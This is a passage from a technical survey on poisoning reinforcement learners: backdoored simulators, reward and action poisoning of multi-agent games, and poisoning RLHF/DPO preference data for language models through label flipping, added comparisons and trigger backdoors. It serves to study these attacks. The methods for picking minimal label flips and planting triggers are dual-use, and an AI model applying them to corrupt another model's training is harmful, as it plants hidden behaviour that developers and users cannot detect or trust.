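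An attacker can gain more control by tampering with a simulator, because developers often train robots in software that somebody else wrote. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that widely used simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only receive actions and return states. The user's own program computes the rewards, so a malicious simulator developer can't see or change them. Their attack, Daze, interferes with the actions instead. If the agent ignores the attacker's chosen action in a state that carries a trigger, the simulator executes random actions for several steps. If the agent obeys, it keeps control and the simulator executes one of its normal actions, so obeying doesn't hurt its performance. Random actions do worse than deliberate ones in almost any useful task, so the agent learns to obey even if the attacker doesn't know what the task is.

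Rathbun and colleagues then moved a trained policy to a real wheeled robot. In a laboratory test, the robot crossed an intersection safely without the trigger, but accelerated and crashed into another robot when the trigger appeared. They describe this as the first backdoor attack on a reinforcement learner to carry over to physical hardware. A similar simulator could teach a target policy throughout the task, without a trigger, if that policy did better than random actions. The owner might then discover the bad behaviour in ordinary testing.

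Attackers could also exploit shared training services, and Rathbun and colleagues mention cloud providers, which run the machines the agent learns on. In federated reinforcement learning, several participants train agents separately and combine what they have learned, so one dishonest participant can affect everyone. Ma et al. (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, lowered performance this way in tasks of widely varying difficulty, but didn't aim for a chosen policy. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) considers an attack on a wireless network controller in which the attacker flips or shrinks the reward whenever the controller is doing well. That attacker must know the environment and the learning algorithm, and the attack also only lowers performance.

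## Can a policy be installed through human preference data?

Hopper and the other simulated robots learn from rewards that a program calculates. Developers of language models often have no such program, because nobody knows a formula for a good answer. Instead, they show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on thousands of these comparisons. The policy here is the model's rule for choosing answers, and anyone who labels or supplies comparisons has some influence over it.

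### From comparisons to a policy

The learner assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y$ to another answer $z$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The annotator picks either answer with equal chance if the two rewards are equal, and picks the better answer 73% of the time if they differ by 1.

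Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from its starting policy $\pi_0$. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_0$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. It then adjusts the policy itself to fit the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model.

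Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare one "stay" with one "move" in the two-state MDP. About 731 will prefer staying, which is worth 1 more. If an attacker flips 232 of their labels, only 499 favour staying, and the learner estimates that moving is slightly better. Making moving appear better by 1 takes 462 flips, because 73% of the comparisons must then favour moving. An attacker who can only add comparisons needs 463 that favour moving to make it appear slightly better, and about 1,718 to make it appear better by 1.

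In this example, a false comparison can't outweigh many honest ones the way an extreme false reward can. But a range check can't detect a false comparison, because every label is one of two permitted values.

### Adding comparisons

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many comparisons an attacker must supply to bring the trained policy within a chosen distance of a target policy. Their attacker knows the environment, the learner and the starting policy, and either writes the whole dataset or adds to an existing one. The learner's reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, and training includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ that pulls the weights toward zero.

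For an RLHF learner with no pull toward $\pi_0$, the attacker can use the test from Rakhsha and colleagues, in which the target must beat each of its neighbours by a margin. The attacker picks weights $w^{\dagger}$ that pass this test and then writes comparisons whose best fit is $w^{\dagger}$. If there are no other data, copies of a single comparison are enough. Let $z$ be the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected option. At $w^{\dagger}$, the pull of $n$ copies must balance the penalty:

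$$n\,\sigma(-w^{\dagger}\!\cdot z)\,z=\lambda w^{\dagger} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\frac{u}{1+e^{u}}=\lambda\|w^{\dagger}\|^2, \qquad u=w^{\dagger}\!\cdot z.$$

The fraction $u/(1+e^u)$ never exceeds about 0.278, because a learner that already fits a comparison well changes little when given another copy. The attacker therefore needs $\lambda\|w^{\dagger}\|^2/0.278$ copies, rounded up. In the two-state MDP, the smallest weights that make always moving best by a Q-value margin of 1 are 0.5 for each "move" and −0.5 for each "stay". Their squared length is 1, so four copies are enough if $\lambda = 1$, and one is enough if the margin is tiny.

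Existing data can greatly increase the number of comparisons the attacker must add, because a clean comparison that contradicts the target can pull harder than any the attacker adds. If the target weights put the rejected option ahead by 2, the clean comparison pulls away from the target with strength $2\sigma(2)$, about 1.76, and the attacker needs more than six comparisons to offset it. If the clean data already favour the target, the attacker doesn't need to add any.

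Nika and colleagues prove upper bounds that grow in proportion to the size $\bar n$ of the existing dataset. For an RLHF learner that makes single choices and is pulled toward $\pi_0$, the bound is

$$\frac{\lambda\|w^{\dagger}\|^2+2\,\bar n\,\|w^{\dagger}\|}{0.278}.$$

With 1,000 clean comparisons, $\lambda = 1$ and weights of length 1, that is about 7,200 added comparisons, or seven times the original dataset. This number is always sufficient but may be far more than necessary. The lower bound, proved for DPO, subtracts $\bar n$, so it weakens as the clean data grow and does not show that the attacker must add more comparisons. A simpler argument shows this for clean comparisons that disagree with the target on average. Their combined pull on a DPO learner grows with their number, while each added comparison pulls with a strength of at most $2\beta$ if features have a length of at most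 1, so the number of added comparisons must grow too.

### Is DPO harder to attack than RLHF?

If there are no other data, attacking DPO takes about $\lambda\|\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_0\|^2/0.278$ comparisons, where $\theta^{\dagger}$ and $\theta_0$ are the parameters of the target and starting policies. With $\lambda = 1$, that is about 32 comparisons at a distance of 3 and 129 at a distance of 6. Nika and colleagues conclude that the farther the target is from the starting policy, the less susceptible DPO is relative to RLHF. They compare the two only for single choices, where actions don't affect the next state, because the standard DPO formula covers only that case.

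DPO is harder to attack than RLHF here because of its penalty. If both learners use the same features, substituting $w=\beta(\theta-\theta_0)$ turns the DPO training problem into the RLHF one with a penalty of $\lambda/\beta^2$ instead of $\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's penalty is 100 times stronger, so an attacker who starts from an empty dataset needs 100 times as many comparisons. An RLHF learner with an equally strong penalty would be just as hard to attack. Once clean data outweigh the penalty, an attacker needs about the same number of comparisons against either method.

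### Flipping labels

Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, which is hard to do when writing text. An annotator can more easily give false labels to existing pairs. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who knows the features and flips as few labels as possible to make a DPO learner adopt a target policy. Their learner is log-linear, meaning the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt.

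Their method relies on the fact that a flip has the same effect whatever the learner currently believes. Suppose the learner gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred. A label for the first answer pulls the policy toward it with a strength of $0.2\beta$, and a label for the second pulls it away with $0.8\beta$. The difference is $\beta$, and it would also be $\beta$ if the learner's estimate were 50% or 99%. The attacker can therefore compute the effect of every flip before training starts. Flipping label $i$ shifts the gradient of the training loss, which determines how the parameters move, by a fixed vector $v_i$. The attacker needs a set of flips $F$ that cancels the gradient $g^{\dagger}$ of the clean loss at the target:

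$$\sum_{i\in F} v_i = -g^{\dagger}.$$

Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general. But each $v_i$ has length at most $2\beta$, so any successful attack needs at least $\|g^{\dagger}\|/(2\beta)$ flips. If 10,000 clean comparisons oppose the target with an average net pull of $0.1\beta$ each, the attacker must flip at least 500 labels, 5% of the total.

Flips have a larger combined effect when their individual effects are similar. Yang and colleagues measure this by coherence, the largest similarity between any two of the vectors $v_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each vector has length 1, ten flips can cancel a gradient of length at most 5.3 when the coherence is 0.2, and at most 9.1 when it is 0.8. If the target requires canceling a longer gradient, no attack with ten flips can reach it exactly.

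They propose two ways to find the flips. One is a greedy search, which repeatedly picks the flip that best matches what remains of the gradient. It provably finds the right flips when coherence is low enough. In a synthetic test with coherence of about 0.197, this guarantee covered only three flips, although the search still found most of the right ones when the number of flips was well above three. The other method uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors. It allows each label to be "flipped" any whole number of times and penalizes every flip with a weight $M$. In the synthetic test, proving that every label gets flipped at most once requires $M$ to be at least 1.69, while proving that the solution uses the fewest flips requires $M$ to be below about 0.68. No value of $M$ satisfied both, but in practice the method worked with $M$ well below 0.68.

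Yang and colleagues ran small tests on human data, using comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and a frozen language model, DistilBERT, to turn the answers into features. In a set of 50 comparisons, the greedy search and the lattice method both recovered all seven intended label flips (14% of the labels). The greedy search took about 0.14 milliseconds and the lattice method 0.69 seconds. With ten intended flips among 401 comparisons (2.5%), the greedy search did better on a subset chosen for low coherence than on a random one.

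In every trial, the researchers chose the flips first and then defined the target by their effect, so a perfect attack always existed. The tests therefore don't show how often an attacker could reach a policy chosen for some other reason. Retraining on the seven flips produced a policy at a distance of 0.224 from the clean one and, in a separate comparison, about 0.012 from the intended one. The small distance from the intended policy is weak evidence that the attack succeeded, because it hardly changed when the lattice method chose the wrong flips.

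### Reaching the same reward model with fewer flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an attack that already works and look for one that changes the labels less but has the same result. When only the last layer of the reward model is trainable, the labels affect the fitted model only through one total per feature, so two sets of labels with the same totals give the same model. If there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of labels have the same totals, and a convex program finds the one closest to the honest labels. Adding features adds constraints, so the smallest change that gives the same result stays the same or grows.

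They tested this on language models trained with DPO. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels to make the model write longer answers. The table shows how much longer its answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

| Dataset and model | Reduction in flips | Increase in length, original attack | Increase in length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
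| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, so the original attack flipped about 8,000 labels and the version with the fewest flips changed about 5,600. The largest reductions in flips came with a weaker effect, which fell by half on Phi-3.5-mini. Two of the theory's assumptions fail here, since DPO trains the whole network instead of one layer, and the program's fractional labels must be rounded. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons and a similar number of features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

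### How much carries over to language models

Yang and colleagues explain that their guarantees don't extend directly to neural networks because the effect of flipping a preference label depends on the network's current parameters. The attacker can therefore calculate that effect only at one setting of the parameters, such as the target. Even if the flips cancel the gradient there, training may end at different parameters. In RLHF, the calculation covers only the reward model, and what the policy learns from a poisoned reward model depends on the second stage of training.

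A language model can also learn the attacker's preference without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs. After training, a Pythia model favoured the attacker's answer over the rejected one in 98.7% of cases, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But on new prompts the attack succeeded 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. DPO trains the model on the relative probability of two answers, so an answer's probability can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, making it more likely than the rejected answer, and the model will still almost never give it.

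Other attacks needed far less data. *SAFER* (2025) cites a DPO experiment in which 0.5% poisoned pairs planted a harmful backdoor, and another attack that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. The backdoor result is compatible with attackers needing more poisoned data as the clean data grows, because a trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean data, so few clean comparisons counteract the attack. Many more would counteract an attempt to change the model's answers to ordinary prompts. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that flips labels only for comparisons on a chosen topic, so that the reward model misjudges answers on that topic.

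These experiments each measured a single behaviour, such as longer answers or a response to a trigger. None specified a complete target policy and measured how close the model came to it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to policy teaching. Slides from Stanford (2026) describe the goal as choosing a subset of a dataset so that a model trained on that subset behaves as if it had a particular system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The target is the model's whole behaviour under that instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a variant of DPO with graded labels, no system prompt fits the resulting data better than the target prompt. In the ordinary version of the method, an attacker flips no labels and writes no answers, so checking the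 comparisons one by one would reveal nothing false.

All of these attacks need preference data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO, a training algorithm that scores answers with rule-based checks, uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. It also cites an attack on GRPO in a decentralized setting, where untrusted computers generated some of the answers used for training. Rule-based checks work for a calculation or a program, but developers still need human judgement, or a model of it, to decide which of two condolence letters is better.

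## Can an attacker install an equilibrium among several learners?

Self-driving cars share roads and trading programs share markets, so each one's reward depends partly on what the others do. An attacker who wants a particular joint behaviour has to steer all of them at once. When designing rewards for a single agent, one only has to work out which policy is best under those rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that rewards for several agents induce an equilibrium instead of an optimum, and that a game may have several equilibria.

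### One incentive for many agents

The earliest extension of policy teaching to groups, *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009), considered agents that share an environment but ignore one another, such as visitors to a website whose developer wants them to view key pages in a certain order. The visitors have different interests but all see the same site, so the developer needs one set of incentives that works for everybody.

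Each visitor adds its own copy of Zhang and Parkes's inequalities. The copies differ only in a constant, because the visitors face the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. The developer can therefore keep only the strictest inequality for each state and action, so the linear program doesn't grow with the number of visitors.

The program may have no solution. Suppose one visitor follows the target policy only if the bonus at page B exceeds the bonus at page A by at least 2, and another only if it exceeds it by at most 1. No single pair of bonuses satisfies both. In that case, Dufton and Larson look for the largest group that one incentive can teach by testing subsets in order of size. Ten visitors have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so this search soon becomes slow. They also propose choosing the incentives that bring everyone's behaviour as close as possible to the target,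 without requiring an exact match.

### Equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma

A Markov game is an MDP with several agents, where the next state and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its policy alone does worse. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each agent's policy is best whatever the others do.

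The prisoner's dilemma, a game with one state and one step, is enough to separate these ideas. Each of two players cooperates or defects, and receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1, although both would earn 3 by cooperating. Suppose an attacker, or a well-meaning teacher, wants to make mutual cooperation a strict Nash equilibrium with a margin of 1. Only the payoffs in the first column matter, where the other player cooperates. There, cooperating earns 2 less than defecting and must earn 1 more, which takes a change of 3 for each player and 6 in total. The attacker could do this by cutting each player's payoff for defecting from 5 to 2.

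But mutual defection is still a strict Nash equilibrium after this change, because a player who cooperates with a defector still gets 0 instead of 1. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p$ and defecting earns $2p + (1-p)$, so cooperating is better only when $p > 1/2$. Two learners that each start out expecting the other to cooperate less than half the time will go on defecting.

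The attacker can remove the second equilibrium by making cooperation dominant. Cooperating must then also be ahead by 1 in the second column, where it is now 1 behind. This takes another 2 per player, for a total of 10.

In a compromise at 8, the attacker makes cooperation dominant for one player and only the best reply to cooperation for the other. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium, but the second player has to realize, or learn, that the first will cooperate.

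### Why not attack each learner separately?

An attack on a single agent treats everyone else as part of the environment. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a game in which this approach wastes effort. Each of two players chooses action 1 or 2. If the other player chooses 1, action 1 earns 3 and action 2 earns 2. If the other player chooses 2, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0. Action 1 is therefore better by 1 whatever the other player does, so an attacker who wants both players to choose it doesn't have to change anything.

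A single-agent attack uses only a player's own actions and rewards. Suppose the dataset contains ten records of each action, and in nine of the ten records for each action, the other player happened to choose the opposite action. Action 1 then averages 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8. An attacker who wanted action 1 to lead by 1 in these averages would change each player's rewards by a total of 16, even though action 1 was already dominant.

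### Poisoning a shared dataset

Wu and colleagues assume the learners plan from a stored dataset, in which each learner can see everybody's actions but only its own rewards. The attacker edits the rewards to try to make the target policy dominant in every state and period, including those the target policy never reaches. The only assumption about the learners' behavior is that they don't take dominated actions.

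In a game with one state and one step, the attacker solves

$$\min_{r^{\dagger}}\ \|r^{0}-r^{\dagger}\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad R_i^{\dagger}(\pi_i^{\dagger},a_{-i})\ \ge\ R_i^{\dagger}(a_i,a_{-i})+\iota$$

for every learner $i$, every other action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. Here $r^0$ and $r^{\dagger}$ are the recorded rewards before and after the attack, $R^{\dagger}$ is the average poisoned reward for each joint action, and $\iota$ is the margin. This is a linear program. If rewards must lie between $-b$ and $b$, it has a solution whenever $\iota \le 2b$, because the attacker can always record $b$ for the target action and $-b$ for everything else.

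More careful learners don't trust averages. They consider every game that is plausible given the data, with each reward known only to within some half-width $\rho$. The attacker then has to make the lowest plausible reward for the target action exceed the highest plausible reward for any other action by $\iota$. In longer games it applies the same requirement to Q-values, working backward from the last period, and the uncertainty accumulates on the way. With $H$ periods, a solution is certain to exist if

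$$\iota \le 2b-(H+1)\,\rho .$$

So an attack on cautious learners needs plenty of data. For example, with two agents that have 5 actions each, 20 states, 10 periods, rewards between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the standard formula for $\rho$ gives a demanding condition. It requires about 1,540 records of every joint action in every state and period, or 7.7 million in all. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. However, Wu and colleagues show that if even one joint action is missing from the data, some learners are impossible to attack this way.

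The total reward change an attacker needs depends on the dominance gaps. A gap is the amount by which a learner's target action falls short of the required lead, for one fixed combination of the others' actions. If every joint action appears in $N$ records and the limits on rewards don't interfere, the smallest successful attack on a one-step game changes rewards by a total of $N$ times the sum of the gaps. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has gaps of 3 and 2, so the total is again 10 with one record of each outcome, or 1,000 with 100 records of each. If the learners allow for an error of 0.5 in each reward, every gap grows by 1 and the total for 100 records of each outcome rises to 1,400.

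Making the target dominant requires more changes as the group grows. With $n$ learners and $A$ actions each, there are $nA^{n-1}$ possible gaps in each state and period, and Wu and colleagues construct datasets in which the attacker must close them all. Ten learners with two actions each have 5,120 gaps per state and period. Making the target a strict Nash equilibrium would require closing only ten of these, one for each learner when the others comply, but the attacker would then have to rely on the learners reaching that equilibrium and not another.

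### Installing mixed behaviour

A target policy can be random, as when a designer wants players to choose rock, paper and scissors equally often. A later paper by Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, allows such targets in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The designer specifies the players' policies and a range for the value of the game, then tries to make those policies the only Nash equilibrium, with a value in that range, while changing the game as little as possible.

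An attacker can make a target the unique equilibrium between two players only if, in each state, both players mix over the same number of actions. Suppose the first player mixes two actions and the second always plays one. The first player must be indifferent between its two actions, so it could shift a little probability from one to the other without loss. The second player's action would remain its best reply, so the game would have another equilibrium.

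In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 otherwise, and in equilibrium both play each side half the time. Suppose the designer wants the first player to show heads three quarters of the time while the second stays at one half. The smallest change, measured by the sum of absolute changes to the first player's payoffs, cuts the stakes to one third whenever the first player shows heads, for a total of 4/3. Lower stakes on heads make heads more common because a player in a mixed equilibrium has to keep the opponent indifferent. When heads matters less to the opponent, the first player has to show it more often to balance tails.

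As with a single agent, there may be no smallest modification because of the strict inequalities. Wu and colleagues solve a convex problem with small margins, then add a tiny random perturbation that almost certainly makes the equilibrium unique. The size of the resulting modification is close to the lower limit.

A mixed Nash equilibrium cannot be strict, because a player who mixes must be indifferent between the actions it mixes. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by letting the designer recommend actions. In a correlated equilibrium, a joint action is drawn at random, each player is told its own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to follow the recommendations before hearing them.

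A traffic light shows how random behaviour can be strict in this sense. Two drivers meet at a crossing, and each earns 1 if exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise. If the light picks one at random to go, both earn 1 when they obey it, but a driver who always goes while the other obeys earns 1 only half the time.

McMahan and colleagues characterize exactly which behaviours a designer can install as a strict equilibrium of each kind in one-step games, and give sufficient conditions for Markov games. A linear program then finds the best rewards between $-B$ and $B$, whether cost is measured offline or online. Even in a strict equilibrium, each player follows the target because it expects the others to, so the designer has to announce the target and be believed.

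In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) also restrict payoffs to a fixed list, such as win, lose and tie, which makes attacks less conspicuous. A general game needs only two permitted values, since the designer can give each player the higher one for its target action and the lower one for anything else. A zero-sum game needs three. If the rows are one player's choices and the columns are the other's, the target payoff must be higher than everything else in its column and lower than everything else in its row.

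Restricting payoffs to a fixed list also removes the need for a margin, because neighbouring values are already separated by a gap. The designer can then find the exact optimum with a fast dynamic program. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma must remain 0, 1, 3 or 5, making cooperation dominant costs 12 instead of 10, but no payoff in the new game would look out of place.

### Learners who are still playing

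*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) studies players who learn a game by playing it repeatedly while a designer changes the payoffs in each round. Each player sees only its own losses. The designer makes the target actions dominant without changing the target outcome's payoffs. The number of rounds in which the players miss the target outcome then grows no faster than their regret, as in a non-target-only attack on one learner. The same bound holds for the total size of the payoff changes, counting only changes to outcomes that actually occur.

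Their version of the prisoner's dilemma counts losses. Two prisoners lose 2 each if both stay silent and 4 each if both confess. If only one confesses, he loses 1 and the other loses 5. A designer working for the mafia wants both to stay silent, so it changes the losses when only one confesses to 2.5 for him and 1.5 for the other. Staying silent then reduces a prisoner's loss by 0.5 if the other is silent and by 2.5 if the other confesses.

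The method fails when the target's payoff is already the lowest allowed. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must play rock against paper loses as much as possible, so no alternative can look worse. Ma, Wu and Zhu therefore report a milder loss for the target at first and gradually move it toward the true one. The target's advantage shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the players still detect it. With standard no-regret players, the total cost grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, the same rate that a small and shrinking reward for "move" achieves in the two-state MDP with bounded rewards.

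In simulations with the no-regret algorithm EXP3.P, the players chose the target outcome in the following share of rounds:

| Game and target | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | Cost per round at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, both silent | 85% | 94% | 98% | 99% | 0.03 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, all three volunteer | 60% | 82% | 94% | 98% | 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons, each farmer grazes 10 sheep | 41% | 77% | 92% | 98% | 0.5 |
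| Rock-paper-scissors, rock against paper | 34% | 60% | 76% | 88% | 0.40 |

The cost in the commons is small relative to that game's losses, which range up to 58. In rock-paper-scissors the cost is not small, because no loss exceeds 1. After ten million rounds, the players still departed from the target 12% of the time. A variant that reported only losses of −1 or 1, chosen at random with the right average, did almost as well. Each reported loss looks normal, but a player who kept count would notice winning or losing at the wrong frequency.

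### Attacks on online multi-agent learners

In a Markov game, the agents' actions also affect the next state. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study an attacker that sits between the agents and such an environment and can change actions, rewards or both. They point out that making the target the only Nash equilibrium isn't enough, because the average play of no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The attacker must also rule out every coarse correlated equilibrium, even an approximate one, that stays away from the target.

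They prove that, as with a single learner, an attacker who changes only rewards and must keep them in range cannot reach some targets. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the target is for the first player to cooperate and the second to defect. The first player then earns 0, the lowest payoff in the game. If the attacker leaves that payoff alone, it can lower the first player's reward for defecting only to 0, so the two actions tie. The theorem covers attack rules that depend only on the current step, state and actions. In a one-step game, the drifting losses of Ma, Wu and Zhu avoid this limit because they change from round to round.

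An attacker who changes only actions again needs something worse than the target to substitute, in this case a joint action that is worse for *every* agent. In the prisoner's dilemma with mutual cooperation as the target, mutual defection qualifies. Whenever someone departs from the target, the attacker replaces the joint action, sometimes with the target and sometimes with mutual defection. For two players, the probability of substituting the target is 0.75 if one player defected and 0.5 if both did. The players then face these payoffs:

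| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 2.5 |
| Player defects | 2.5 | 2 |

Cooperation is now better by 0.5 in both columns, although every payoff the players receive is a real one.

Rangi and colleagues' combined attack needs the least information. Whenever an agent picks a non-target action, the attack executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. This also helps the attacker when there are several learners, because every agent's target action reaches the environment on every step. Each agent therefore plays against partners who always seem to comply, and the game splits into separate, easy problems.

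If each of $m$ agents has regret at most $\mathcal R(T)$ over $T$ steps, the attack's expected total cost is at most $2m\,\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$, where $R_{\min}$ is the smallest reward that any agent gets under the target policy. For example, if two agents each have a regret of 1,000 over a million steps and $R_{\min}$ is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost is at most about 6,700. The attack can't teach the first player to cooperate with a defector, because the player earns 0 for doing so, which makes $R_{\min}$ 0.

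Liu and Lai also treat an attacker who has a goal but doesn't know which policy would achieve it. For the first part of training, this attacker overrides all the agents' actions to explore the environment, and reports a reward of 1 to every agent so that they learn nothing from this phase. It then installs the best policy it has found. If exploration takes about $K^{2/3}$ of $K$ episodes, both the attack cost and the attacker's own shortfall grow as $K^{2/3}$. With a million episodes, the attacker would have to control every action for about 10,000 of them, which few attackers outside the training system could do.

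### Paying players to move to a better equilibrium

A benevolent designer usually can't lower anyone's payoff. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study whether a mediator that can only make payments can move no-regret players from a bad equilibrium to a good one.

In a prisoner's dilemma where an attacker or a regulator has cut the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The mediator can make cooperation dominant by promising 1.5 to anyone who cooperates while the other player defects. Cooperating then earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. Once both players cooperate, the mediator pays nothing. In general, the mediator compensates players for others' deviations and adds a small bonus for the target action. The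 bonus is necessary when the equilibrium isn't strict.

No fixed total budget is enough for every number of rounds $T$, because no-regret players may keep experimenting in a number of rounds that grows with $T$, and their experiments can trigger payments. But the average payment per round can shrink to zero. In games where players choose once and simultaneously in each round, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.03 after a million rounds.

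Steering is harder in games with successive moves if the mediator sees only the moves players made, not what they would have done in situations that did not arise. The mediator then cannot always steer players if each round's payment has a constant limit. If the limit may grow as $T^{1/8}$, steering works, but at the slower rate of $T^{-1/8}$, which is about 0.18 after a million rounds. To reach an equilibrium in which players randomize, the mediator must also be able to give them advice, as the traffic light does.

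All of this depends on the target already being an equilibrium. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, so a mediator who can only add money must pay each player at least 2 in every round of mutual cooperation. Over a million rounds, that comes to at least 4 million for the two players. An attacker who can cut the payoff for defecting pays almost nothing once the players cooperate. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on such constant payments for two-player games. Controlling what the players know doesn't remove the need for these payments, but revealing information once, before play begins, speeds up convergence by a constant factor.

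*Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* shows that deciding whether players will move from one equilibrium to another without any reward is NP-complete, and that even approximating the smallest reward sufficient to move them is hard in general.

### Attacking through a fellow agent

In some systems an attacker can't change the rewards or the learners' commands but controls one of the participants. For example, a rival company might run one of the cars at the crossing. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues study an attacker who changes the behaviour of one agent, the peer, while the other agent, the victim, learns the best response to it. The attacker's penalty is the distance between the peer's new policy and its normal one.

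Their smallest example has a peer that can choose $a$ or $b$, and a victim that can choose $a$, $b$ or nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and $r$ for doing nothing, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. Normally, the peer always plays $a$, so the victim does too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

Suppose $r$ is 0.7 and the margin is 0.1. The victim's expected reward for matching must then be at most 0.6, so the peer has to play each action at least 40% of the time. The closest such policy to normal plays $b$ 40% of the time, which changes the two action probabilities by a total of 0.8. If $r$ were below 0.6, the attack would be impossible, because one of the two actions always matches at least half the time. An attacker who could poison rewards would only have to raise $r$ to 1.1.

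Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, by turning logical formulas into two-agent environments where an attack exists exactly when the formula can be true. The difficulty resembles that of transition poisoning, because the peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state. The problem becomes easy if the peer has no influence on transitions and every state remains reachable.

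For the general case, they propose a cautious search. It calculates how often each state occurs under the current policies, treats those frequencies as fixed, and solves a convex problem that lets each of the peer's action probabilities change by at most 0.01, then repeats. They tested it on a two-agent version of Rakhsha and colleagues' navigation task and on a warehouse task, where the victim decides how much stock to buy and the attacker controls demand. In the warehouse, the attacker wanted the victim to keep restocking to 7 items. In both tasks, the search could find attacks with a much lower attack cost than simple hand-written policies. With larger steps, it became unstable in the warehouse, where some states may become unreachable.

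The attack cost rose as the required margin grew or as the peer followed its normal policy more often, and eventually the search found no attack. The effect of the peer's normal policy matters in practice because an attacker may control the peer only part of the time.

They also trained neural-network attackers on two tasks with continuous positions, one on a line and one in a plane. The victim earned more the closer it got to a goal, and the attacker tried to make it stop at a certain distance. They alternated between training a model of the victim and adjusting the attacker, with more training for the victim. When the objective gave enough weight to success, the attackers brought the victim closer to the target behaviour than hand-written policies did. Modelling the victim's learning clearly helped on the line but made little difference in the plane, where an attacker trained against a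 victim with fixed random behaviour did about as well.

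## What can a learner do if its rewards may have been poisoned?

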